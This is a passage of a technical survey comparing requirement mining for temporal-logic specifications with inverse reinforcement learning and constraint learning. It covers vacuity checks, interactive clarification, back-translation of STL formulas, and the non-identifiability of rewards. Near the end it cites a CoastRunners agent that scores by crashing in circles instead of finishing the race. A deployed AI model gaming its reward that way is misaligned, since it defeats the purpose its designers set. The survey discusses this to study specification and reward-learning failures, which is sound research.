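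Dokhanchi and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such defects. It first uses a solver to check whether at least one run satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. If not, the formula is useless as a requirement. The program then checks whether any of the conditions joined by "and" follows from the others. In a separate study, someone had formalized the same requirement as "the speed goes over 100 within 30 seconds, and the speed goes over 100 within 20 seconds". The 30-second condition adds nothing, which suggests that the writer was trying to express "for 20 seconds". Finally, the program looks for smaller parts that have no effect, such as the part about 100 in "within 10 seconds, either the speed is above 100 or it exceeds 80 within another 10 seconds". Deleting that part changes nothing, because a car above 100 is also above 80.

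In the separate study, 30 participants, 20 from a university and 10 from industry, used a graphical tool to formalize ten requirements for cars. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran their program on 87 of the resulting formulas. Five failed the first check, nine had a redundant condition, five had a part with no effect, and 68 passed.

Some of the 68 may still be wrong, because the program checks only the formula's logic. "Always speed < 155.5" passes every check because some runs satisfy it, others violate it, and it has only one part. It would also pass with 120 or 5,000 as the threshold, so these checks can't distinguish one threshold from another.

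Another of Dokhanchi and colleagues' checks also uses traces, and it matters more for mining. Suppose the template is "whenever the driver brakes hard, the speed falls below 10 within τ seconds", and nobody brakes hard in any recording. The formula then holds for every τ, and a tool that selects the tightest value returns τ = 0. The recordings contain no evidence about hard braking, yet the result looks like a very demanding requirement. Their program detects that the condition, here hard braking, never occurs in a trace and reports the trace for inspection.

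A requirement can be flagged as redundant even when nobody has made a mistake. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, ran similar checks on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure, and two were flagged as redundant. One covers what happens when the venous pressure falls below a lower limit. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the low pressure never occurs if the machine meets all its requirements. Hall and Eiers treat such a result as a reason for an engineer to look, not as a verdict. This is sensible because the solver assumes that the machine meets every other requirement. Deleting the low-pressure requirement might remove the response to a pressure drop in a machine that has failed.

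### Accepting correct behavior and rejecting incorrect behavior

Finding a wrong threshold requires comparing the formula with examples of what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes two measures for this. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behavior and complete if it rejects incorrect behavior.

Lahiri writes about ordinary programs, where a test consists of an input and its correct output. Such tests can be used to measure a specification's soundness and completeness before the program is finished. Soundness is measured by checking that the specification accepts every test. Completeness is measured by changing the outputs to wrong ones and counting the share that the specification rejects.

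In Lahiri's main example, the language model GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the specification accepts the correct result, [2, 3], but it also accepts [2] and the empty list. An empty list has no elements that could break either rule, so a program that always returns one would satisfy the specification. The repaired version requires an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

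This mistake resembles the one in the survey, since both involve an "implies" that is too weak. But a check for formulas that are always true would miss this one, because the specification rejects some results, such as [2, 5].

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri had found the weakness by changing the output of a test. At least two other specifications that reviewers had rated strong were also too weak. Whether this method finds a weakness depends on which changes the tester makes. In the example above, the tester has to remove an element. Changing [2, 3] to [2, 3, 5] reveals nothing, because the specification correctly rejects the extra 5.

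*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case, a function that filters odd numbers from a list. A check based on deliberate changes to the output accepted a specification that didn't require the numbers to stay in order, but the paper's own test-based check rejected it. *MutDafny* (2025) alters the program instead. If a program with a deliberate fault still satisfies the specification, the specification may be too weak. Lahiri argues that the changes should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, which is hard to guarantee.

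### The two measures applied to 155.5 mph

The mined limit for the gearbox model was 155.5 mph, but the designer wanted 120 mph. Every run the designer would accept stays at or below 120 mph, so the mined formula accepts all of them and is therefore sound.

For completeness, we can take an acceptable run that peaks at 110 mph and raise its peak above 120. If the new peaks are spread evenly between 120 and 200, the formula rejects only those from 155.5 upward, about 56% of them. If we instead use only runs that the model can produce, the formula rejects none, because 155.5 is the model's top speed. After a thorough search, any mined bound will score zero on this second test, because it allows everything the system does. (With a wanted limit of 160 mph the formula would be complete but not sound, because it would reject an acceptable run that peaks at 158.)

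The second test would expose the problem immediately, but only if someone already knows which runs are unacceptable. This is easier in the common elements example, where almost any change to the correct list makes it wrong. A car that peaks at 115 mph instead of 110, however, is still within the intended limit. If a tester treated every changed trace as wrong, the strictest formula would get the best score whatever the designer wanted. Lahiri's measures can therefore show how far a formula departs from a set of judgments, but for most signals a person has to supply those judgments.

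### Asking about cases where candidates disagree

A person can judge only a limited number of cases, so it helps to choose informative ones. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that does this for AI-written code. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for one request. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and prefers the test that splits them most evenly between passing and failing. The user says whether that test should pass, and TiCoder removes the programs whose results don't match the answer. With an even split, either answer removes about half the candidates.

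Lahiri gives the example of a user who requests a program to find the shared elements of two lists and is asked whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should produce [2, 2]. A user who says no rules out every program that keeps duplicates, without reading any code or noticing in advance that the request was ambiguous.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers. The original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, one of five suggested programs was correct, and the participant had to find it or say that none was right.

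| What the assistant did | Correct evaluations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% | 328 s |
| First asked whether two tests should pass | 84% | 284 s |
| First asked for the correct output of two tests | 64% | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (p = 0.001). The difference between 40% and 64% is not, and neither are the differences in time.

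This is encouraging, but the setup favored the assistants that asked questions. The researchers chose tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to examine. The task descriptions also specified what the programs should do, and participants could ask the interviewer about them. The study therefore shows that good questions help people find a program that meets a known goal, but it does not show that they help people decide on the goal.

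Participants also made mistakes when answering. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When asked whether the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] should be 0, everyone correctly said yes. When asked for the answer without a suggestion, half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had suggested it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder removes every correct program. The researchers recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

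Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on standard programming problems, with a simulated user who always answered according to a hidden correct solution. On one set of problems, a single question raised the accuracy of GPT-4-32k's first suggestion from 67% to 82%. They describe such figures as an upper bound on what real users could achieve.

### A run that separates two formulas

The same approach works for temporal formulas if the questions are about traces. In the earlier robot example, the developer had to think of a quick crossing of the dangerous region R to choose between "never in R" and "whenever the robot is in R, it eventually leaves". A program that searches for a trace satisfying one formula but not the other would produce such a crossing, and the developer would only have to say whether it was acceptable.

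For STL, a falsifier can search for a run that distinguishes two candidate formulas. Suppose the mined formula is "always speed < 155.5" and the alternative is "always speed < 120". The falsifier looks for a run that satisfies the first and violates the second, both by as wide a margin as possible. The best run peaks at about 138 mph, midway between the limits. If the designer rejects this run, the mined formula is ruled out because it allows the run.

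However, the stricter formula has to be among the candidates. The mining loop won't produce it, so it would have to come from a source such as a document or an engineer's guess. If the rival limit is 160 mph instead, no run of this model can distinguish the two formulas, because the car can't go that fast. Either formula would then do for this gearbox, but a faster version might satisfy one and violate the other.

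*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* builds a complete procedure for learning LTL formulas on finite traces from such questions. The program starts with a few labeled traces and lists every formula up to a certain size that fits them. It compares its current best guess with another formula from the list, finds a trace that satisfies only one of them, and prompts the user to label it. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, and usually many others. If no such trace exists, the two are equivalent, and the program drops the second without prompting the user.

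The paper tested this on 36 target formulas, and the program identified all of them when it compared every rival. When any sequence of events was possible, it needed an average of 16.2 labeled traces, including the ten starting examples, even though the list could be drawn from as many as 5.1 million generated formulas. But the answers came from a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. One wrong label from a real user would remove the correct formula from the list. The researchers also based the size limit on the size of the target, which an engineer wouldn't know.

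The user can also give hints in plain language, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". In a robot example, this hint reduced the number of labeled traces from 20 to 16. Hints are safer for deciding which rival formulas to try first than for restricting the search. False hints never stopped the program from finding the target when it used them only to order the rivals, but using them to restrict the search reduced its success from 100 out of 100 runs to 74 or 58, depending on the type of hint.

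For STL, Linard and Tůmová's *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) also uses queries, but it queries the system under test, so its hypothesis converges to the system's actual behavior, including any fault. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) comes closer to a designer's intent because it combines an ambiguous description of a robot's task with a few demonstrations and asks the user to clarify, although its evaluation relied on an "oracle" user. Gavran and colleagues, whose work is summarized in the paper on distinguishing queries, ask users to assess behaviors that distinguish candidate formulas in LTL rather than STL. Doing the same with mined STL formulas and real designers seems technically feasible, since falsifiers already exist.

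To find ambiguity in a written requirement, Hall and Eiers have a language model formalize the same sentence five times, then use a solver to look for a situation in which the versions differ. For a rule about the temperature of dialysis fluid, the versions differed at exactly 33°C and 40°C because the sentence didn't make clear whether the end points were allowed. Twelve of the 64 requirements had more than one distinct version.

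The language model then rewrote the 12 sentences until its translations agreed. This made the wording clear, but it doesn't show that the model chose the reading the designers intended. The designers should decide whether a patient's machine may run at exactly 40°C, but under this procedure they see the issue only when they review the rewritten sentence. They would be less likely to overlook it if they were asked about the 40°C case directly.

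### From English to STL, with corrections

Ambiguity is one reason translation from natural language to STL fails. *ClarifySTL* (2026) detects vague wording and asks the user about it before writing a formula. But a program can also mistranslate a clear sentence, and questions asked beforehand won't reveal that error.

In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) have users check each formula by reading it in English. A language model translates the user's requirement into STL, and the system translates the formula back into English. The user compares the translation with what they meant and either accepts it or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. In one example, a user wanted a projector room's blackout blind to remain closed for five minutes, but the first formula was translated back as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected, and the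 next formula used "always" instead of "eventually".

Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements written by experts. In these tests, a language model simulated the user, judging the formulas and writing the corrections. They also ran 280 sessions with real people, using 40 requirements with each model. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Translator | Correct at first attempt | Correct with simulated feedback | Accepted by real users |
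|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

The content of the feedback mattered. When the simulated user said only that the formula was wrong and asked for another attempt, Qwen3.8-Max reached 89.9% in that experiment, compared with 99.5% when it received specific corrections. Trying again without them therefore helped very little. The smallest model, which was not part of that comparison, hardly improved even with specific corrections, probably because it couldn't use them.

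Experts checked 634 formulas that the automated procedure had accepted and found 629 correct, which supports the simulated results. The real users accepted a formula in 202 of their 280 sessions, but as Ye and Yin acknowledge, acceptance doesn't prove that the formula matches the intent.

An accurate translation back into English makes a wrong operator or a missing condition easier to notice, but users can still miss the formula's consequences. A robot could satisfy the earlier capture-the-flag formula without ever bringing the flag home, yet a user could easily accept an accurate translation of it. A trace in which the robot is standing at the flag when the game ends would show the problem. Users would probably benefit from seeing both the translation and a few unusual runs that the formula permits.

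Checking formulas without the user works less well. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores each translation by how well it matches the original sentence when translated back, and by how often repeated translations agree. Given one correct and one incorrect STL formula, either score alone ranks the incorrect one as more suspicious only about 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system can still limit how many wrong formulas it lets through, but it also withholds many correct ones. The limit also depends on reference formulas that someone has already judged correct.

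### What language adds, and what only the user can settle

A sentence can express a requirement that every recording violates. "Keep the car below 120" is clear even if every recorded run reaches 150, but a tool that has to fit the recordings can't return that limit. A sentence can also say what a pump should do if a sensor fails, even if no sensor ever has, and it can state exceptions and reasons. Lahiri makes a similar point that Daikon can't capture intent beyond observed behavior. Language models that wrote conditions from descriptions of Java functions caught about one in eight real bugs in a standard collection, including some that Daikon missed.

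But a sentence helps with the gearbox limit only if it includes the number 120. Ye and Yin note that people often leave out thresholds and conditions, and that what they write may differ from what they want. In their set of 500 requirements, 43 lacked information that a formula would need. A language model can fill such a gap with a plausible number, which will then appear in an accurate translation back into English, and the user has to notice that they didn't supply it.

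Mining can help at this point by giving the designer something to react to. If the designer wrote "below 120" and the mined bound is 155.5 mph, the engineer can show them a run at 138 mph and ask what should change. If the designer wrote only "not too fast", the same run may help them choose a number.

No method described here can check that choice independently. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and the experiments with simulated users avoid this problem by treating a reference program or formula as the intent. A program can at least check a real designer's answers against one another. If the designer asks for a limit of 120 and then approves a run that reaches 123 while overtaking, the program can flag the conflict, but only the designer can say whether the approval was a mistake or the limit needs an exception for overtaking.

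## Learning rewards and constraints from behavior

When nobody can question a designer, or the designer's answers conflict, behavior is another source of evidence about what people want. A driver who slows down before every school reveals a preference without stating it. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to try to infer such preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, instead start with "observed, optimal behavior" and look for the reward function.

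*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts two motives for learning rewards from behavior, which were to model how people and animals learn and to obtain a reward for training an artificial agent. Another argument was that a reward often describes behavior much more briefly than a policy does. For example, a list of every turn a taxi driver makes would be very long, while "reach the destination quickly" is short and still applies in a new town.

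Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and requirement mining both look for a short statement that accounts for many recordings. But the reward that IRL infers describes what someone is trying to achieve, which a mined formula does not. If IRL worked without further assumptions, it could supply the intent that the traces lack.

### A reward of zero explains everything

Ng and Russell model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. A discount factor γ, such as 0.9, reduces the weight of rewards with each step. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

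If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a total reward of zero, so every policy is optimal. A zero reward is therefore equally consistent with a driver who stops at red lights and a driver who runs them.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the general condition as a set of inequalities. Suppose the agent takes action 1 in every state, which we can arrange by renumbering the actions. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action 1, Pₐ the matrix for another action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. Then R explains the behavior exactly when, for every a,

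(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The vector (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward if the agent continues as observed. The inequality therefore means that switching to action a for one step never leads to better states on average. When R = 0, the left side is zero, so the condition holds.

Requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but not rewards arbitrarily close to it, as Skanda Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of Ng and Russell's paper. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward that maximizes the total margin by which the observed action beats the next best one, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. If the penalty is too heavy, the chosen reward is zero everywhere again, so they suggest setting the penalty just below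 that point.

A reward of zero is consistent with any behavior, just as the formula "true" holds on every trace. Choosing the reward that favors the observed behavior over alternatives by a wide margin is like choosing the tightest formula in mining. Both are sensible ways to choose among answers that fit equally well, but neither adds information about what the agent wants.

### Goals and flaws in pursuing them

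People don't behave optimally, and an observer may not know how far they fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what the observer can then infer about their preferences. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behavior if the planner, given that reward, produces it.

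Suppose a driver takes a slow road to work every morning. At least five pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward | What it means for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behavior whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Has no preferences and drives from habit |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | Wants exactly this route |
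| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | Dislikes this route and always picks the worst option |
| Plans sensibly but misjudges traffic | High for arriving early | Wants to be early and makes a mistake |
| Does the reverse of what the planner above would do with the same reward | High for arriving late | Wants to be late and fails |

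The behavior is not evidence for the fourth explanation over the others, though most people would choose it. Any reward is compatible with any behavior, because the first planner in the table produces the same behavior whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state, so watching the driver for longer doesn't help.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this preference worsens the problem. A compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The first three pairs in the table add almost nothing to that minimum. The fourth must also specify which actions are mistakes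 and how serious they are, so it is probably longer. The fifth is about as simple as the fourth, since a program can produce it from the fourth by inserting two minus signs.

The claim that the sensible pair is longer is the least certain part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with examples. One is anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. The bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's planner would need many such details. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages they consider reasonable. But even without the conjecture, simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite.

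The diesel controller with the wrong table entry fits this pattern. Its designers might have wanted the pressure to oscillate and built the controller correctly, or they might have wanted it to settle and made a mistake. Both explanations predict the same traces, but the first is shorter because it doesn't need to include the wrong entry or its correct value. A preference for short explanations would therefore have favored the one the designers rejected.

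Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot provide. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. People judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Researchers can still use IRL, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and the accuracy of the inferred reward depends on that choice.

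Most methods assume noisy rationality, meaning that people are more likely to choose more valuable actions. This resembles the idea of Ammons and colleagues that common behavior is often correct, and it fails in the same way when people repeat the same mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much error such assumptions tolerate and find that assuming perfect optimality tolerates none. With a common version of noisy rationality, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the person chooses the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their other choices.

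In practice, more realistic models of people make inferred rewards more accurate. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors, which shrank as the model improved.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards an observer can't distinguish even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how the agent plans.

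One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, we could give a robot 9 points for entering the kitchen and take away 10 when it leaves one step later. Discounted by one step, the 10 points are worth 9, so the visit doesn't change the total. To keep the balance during longer visits, we take away 1 point for each extra step in the kitchen. The robot behaves the same with or without these rewards, so we can't tell from its behavior whether they exist. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general state spaces. With fixed dynamics and a common model of near-optimal behavior, we can infer the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that never occur.

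Chance is another source of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and a safe alternative gives a reward of 3. The agent's choice depends only on the risky action's average reward, and the three reward functions below all give that action the same average at these odds.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Average when A has a 50% chance | Average when A has a 51% chance |
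|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4.9 |
| −995 | 1,005 | 5 | −15 |

At even odds, an agent with any of these rewards prefers the gamble to the safe 3, so no number of demonstrations can tell the rewards apart. But if the chance of A rises by one percentage point, an agent with the third reward should switch to the safe alternative. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the dynamics change at all, even slightly and in only one state, some rewards that fit the old behavior are as wrong under the new dynamics as Skalse and Abate's measure allows.

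This result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't mean learned rewards usually fail so badly. A tool biased toward small rewards would never return the third row. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the ambiguity in the table also disappears if the reward may depend only on the state and action, not on the outcome; potential shaping still remains.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward consistent with the data leads to the same decision. Most kinds of data are sufficient if the learned reward is used only to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Similarly, whether anyone intended the gearbox's mined minimum time in second gear matters only when someone applies that number to another version of the gearbox.

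Behavior also tells us little about the reward in situations the agent never enters. If an optimal driver never leaves the road, we can infer that driving into a ditch was not worthwhile, but little about what would be best once there. The reward in the ditch is almost unconstrained, much as a mined rule about hard braking is arbitrary if nobody in the recordings braked hard.

### A learned constraint that contains the brakes

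Inverse constraint learning applies the same approach to prohibitions. The learner knows the expert's goal, such as reaching a destination, and looks for the rule that explains why the expert passed up better ways of reaching it. This resembles mining a safety requirement from safe runs. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) asked what such a method recovers in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

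Qadri and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which something has gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains those states and all states from which failure is inevitable, such as a car one meter from the tree at high speed. They show that the method recovers the tube.

An expert who never fails also never enters the tube, since every path from there ends in failure. Forbidding the tree therefore leads to the same behavior as forbidding the tube, and safe demonstrations can't show which of the two the expert had in mind. The learner marks a state as forbidden if an unconstrained driver would visit it but the expert doesn't. If the expert's runs cover every state outside the tube, the forbidden states are exactly the tube. That much coverage is hard to get from one task, but many tasks with different starts and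 destinations come closer.

To test this, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. For each version, they trained driving programs that were given the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations, and learned a constraint from them. They also calculated the true tubes with a separate numerical method.

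The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the sluggish car's constraint covered a larger area around the same obstacle. Qadri and colleagues attribute the imperfect match to states that the demonstrations rarely covered. They also explain that earlier researchers could overlook the effect because they often used agile systems, for which the tube is hardly larger than the obstacle.

For example, suppose a car follows a truck that might stop dead at any moment. If we ignore the driver's reaction time, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. From 20 meters per second (m/s), it needs 40 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² and 25 m if it brakes at 8 m/s².

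Both drivers want only to avoid hitting the truck. But a perfect learner would infer "at 20 m/s, stay at least 40 m behind" from the first car and "at least 25 m" from the second. The 15 m difference comes entirely from the brakes.

The learned rule is useful for the car it came from, because a warning at 40 m arrives while the driver can still stop. A warning on contact with the truck would match the driver's wish more literally but would come too late to help. Qadri and colleagues similarly describe the tube as helpful for finding safe policies but difficult to transfer.

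Under the 40 m rule, the car with the better brakes keeps 15 m more than it needs. The 25 m rule can be dangerous for the car with the weaker brakes, depending on how we use it. If an alarm sounds at 25 m and the truck stops at that moment, the car hits the truck at about 12 m/s. But a planning program that knows about the weak brakes would keep 40 m anyway, because the full rule forbids gaps below v²/16 at every speed v, and a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can obey it until it stops only if it starts at least 40 m away.

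A mined STL formula would depend even more on the setting. A cautious driver of the first car might never come closer than 60 m, so the tight bound would be 60 m. Constraint learning can do better because it assumes that the expert is pursuing a goal and would go closer if that helped. That assumption is wrong if the driver is cautious out of habit.

### Task specifications from demonstrations

A temporal formula can serve as a reward if a run earns 1 for satisfying it and 0 for violating it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can then be used to find a temporal formula. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), by Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, draws on earlier work in both specification mining and IRL.

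*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) shows how it helps to assume that the agent has a purpose. The program searches for a task, expressed as a state machine, that would make the demonstrations likely. It alternates between guessing labels for runs that nobody demonstrated, favoring labels that would make the expert's behavior less surprising, and searching for tasks that agree with those labels. In the experiments, one or two demonstrations were enough to identify a task efficiently.

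For example, suppose a robot walks around a puddle when a straight path through it would be shorter. The detour would be surprising if the task were only to reach the far side. The program can make it less surprising by labeling the straight path as unacceptable and looking for a task that excludes it. This gives the program a negative example that no one had to demonstrate. The algorithms of Roy and colleagues also create negative examples, but only because they are designed to favor strict formulas. Here the robot's detour is a reason to reject the straight path, unless the detour was a mistake.

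Not all work on demonstrations makes this assumption. In *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (2020), a person returns a pepper shaker to its place beside the salt, and a program learns how much distance the person keeps from fragile objects. The paper describes the learned specifications as "the observed regularities in the human behavior", so they are descriptions in the same sense as mined formulas. A person may keep away from a glass to protect it, or because their arm moves more easily on the other side.

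*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* also uses "demonstrations" to mean ordinary labeled traces. Its contribution is a way to learn from faulty recordings. If a sensor may have recorded one value wrongly, the formula has to fit at least one trace that differs from the recording in at most one value. A recording of two true-or-false signals over two steps has five such traces, including the original.

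One test used an air conditioning system with the rule "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of four experiments, the new method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". The paper acknowledges that this result reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature, but still describes it as closer to the intended behavior than an older tool's results.

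The learned formula is wrong as a requirement. A system that never turns on satisfies it, even with people sitting in a hot room, and a system that follows the real rule can violate it, because the last person may leave just as the cooling starts. The paper also tested the method on six common formula patterns, and none of the ten results was identical to its target. An exact match would have been difficult, since the recordings had deliberate errors and the method was allowed to misclassify up to a quarter of the recordings. Still, the cooling example shows how easily a method can learn a regularity instead of a purpose. People want cooling because they are hot, which a correlation between cooling and occupancy doesn't capture.

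### How far the analogy goes

Requirement mining and reward learning share three problems. First, many formulas or rewards fit the same data. Second, both methods copy faults, because a bug becomes part of a formula and a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Third, the results of both depend on the system that produced the data. The learned gap behind the truck depends on the brakes, and the gearbox's mined limit of "no faster than 12.20 seconds to 100 mph" depends on the engine.

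Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the recorded behavior came from an agent with goals, while specification mining does not. A mined formula such as "always x ≤ 97" is true of the recorded runs whether the system was designed well, designed badly or not designed at all. An IRL result such as "the driver prefers the slow road" is a claim about the agent's goals, so it can be false even if it fits every recording perfectly. When IRL's assumptions about the agent are roughly right, it can also learn from the options the agent didn't choose. Having only positive examples is therefore less limiting for IRL than for mining, but only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

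The consequences of an error also depend on how people use the result. A wrong formula used as a monitor raises false alarms or misses faults, but the monitored system carries on as before. A program that optimizes a reward searches for whatever scores highest, which may be far from anything in the data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it could score more points by crashing around in circles. That reward came from the game's score, but optimizing a reward learned from demonstrations carries the same danger, because the reward is least certain in situations that no demonstration covered and a strong optimizer may well end up there.

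This second difference comes from how formulas and rewards are used. Kouteili and colleagues built a FrozenLake controller from a mined rule, and it walked into a hole. A controller built from the learned air conditioning rule could leave the cooling off forever. Used as a monitor, the same rule would only raise an occasional false alarm and miss rooms that stay hot. Engineers who go from monitoring a system with a mined formula to controlling it with that formula therefore take on the risks of reward learning, and should demand much better evidence that the formula captures the designer's intent.

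### Several environments and other kinds of feedback

One way researchers in reward learning address the ambiguity is to observe the same expert in more than one environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite results showing that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve it. This is consistent with the impossibility results of Skalse and Abate because the reward here depends only on the state and action.

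Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so Villin and colleagues let the program choose the environment for the next one. It first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how uncertain the estimate is in each direction, and picks the environment where a demonstration would give the most information about the most uncertain directions. In their experiments, this approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

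The method keeps a range of plausible rewards instead of a single best guess. Requirement miners could similarly report every limit that fits, such as "between 95 and 130", along with the run that would narrow the range most. But the range is reliable only if the model of the expert is. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and show that if this assumption is wrong, the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short. So the method addresses the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

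Qadri and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for constraints, which is to learn one from each of several systems and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. For the two cars, the resulting rule requires a gap of 25 m at 20 m/s. The rule no longer depends on the weaker brakes but still depends on the stronger ones, so it approaches "don't hit the truck" only if the set includes vehicles that can stop almost instantly. They leave this idea for future work and did not test it.

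Another response is to ask for other kinds of feedback. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds: demonstrating a task, saying which of two runs is better, correcting a run, and stopping a run. If the person makes no mistakes, feedback of any kind can be translated into statements that one run is worth at least as much as another, and each statement rules out some reward functions.

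With five pieces of feedback of the same type, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because one demonstration implies that many alternatives were worse, and emergency stops narrowed them least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. People can compare runs that no sensible expert would demonstrate, so comparisons give information about parts of the reward that demonstrations don't cover.

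Comparisons might even distinguish a driver's objection to hitting the truck from the limits of the car's brakes. We could show the driver of the first car one clip that ends with the car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind the truck, and another that includes a collision. A driver who objects only to the collision should not object to the first clip. But people may judge a clip by what they expect to happen next.

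Occasional errors in comparisons can be informative too. In a common model, a person prefers run X to run Y with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is X's total reward minus Y's. If people choose X 73% of the time, d is about 1; at 95%, it is about 2.9. Perfectly consistent answers would show only which run is better, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on people making errors in exactly the way the model assumes, and on having unlimited data.

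Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their method therefore picks environments that complement one another, then picks feedback within each. Rewards learned this way led to better decisions in new environments than rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread evenly. But the teacher in this study already knows the right reward and has to convey it, so the results don't cover designers who are still working out what they want.

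Amin, Jiang and Singh propose a procedure closer to ordinary work with a designer. An agent performs a series of tasks for a person, and whenever it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what it should have done. This resembles the mining loop with its counterexamples, except that the person's behavior takes precedence over the system's.

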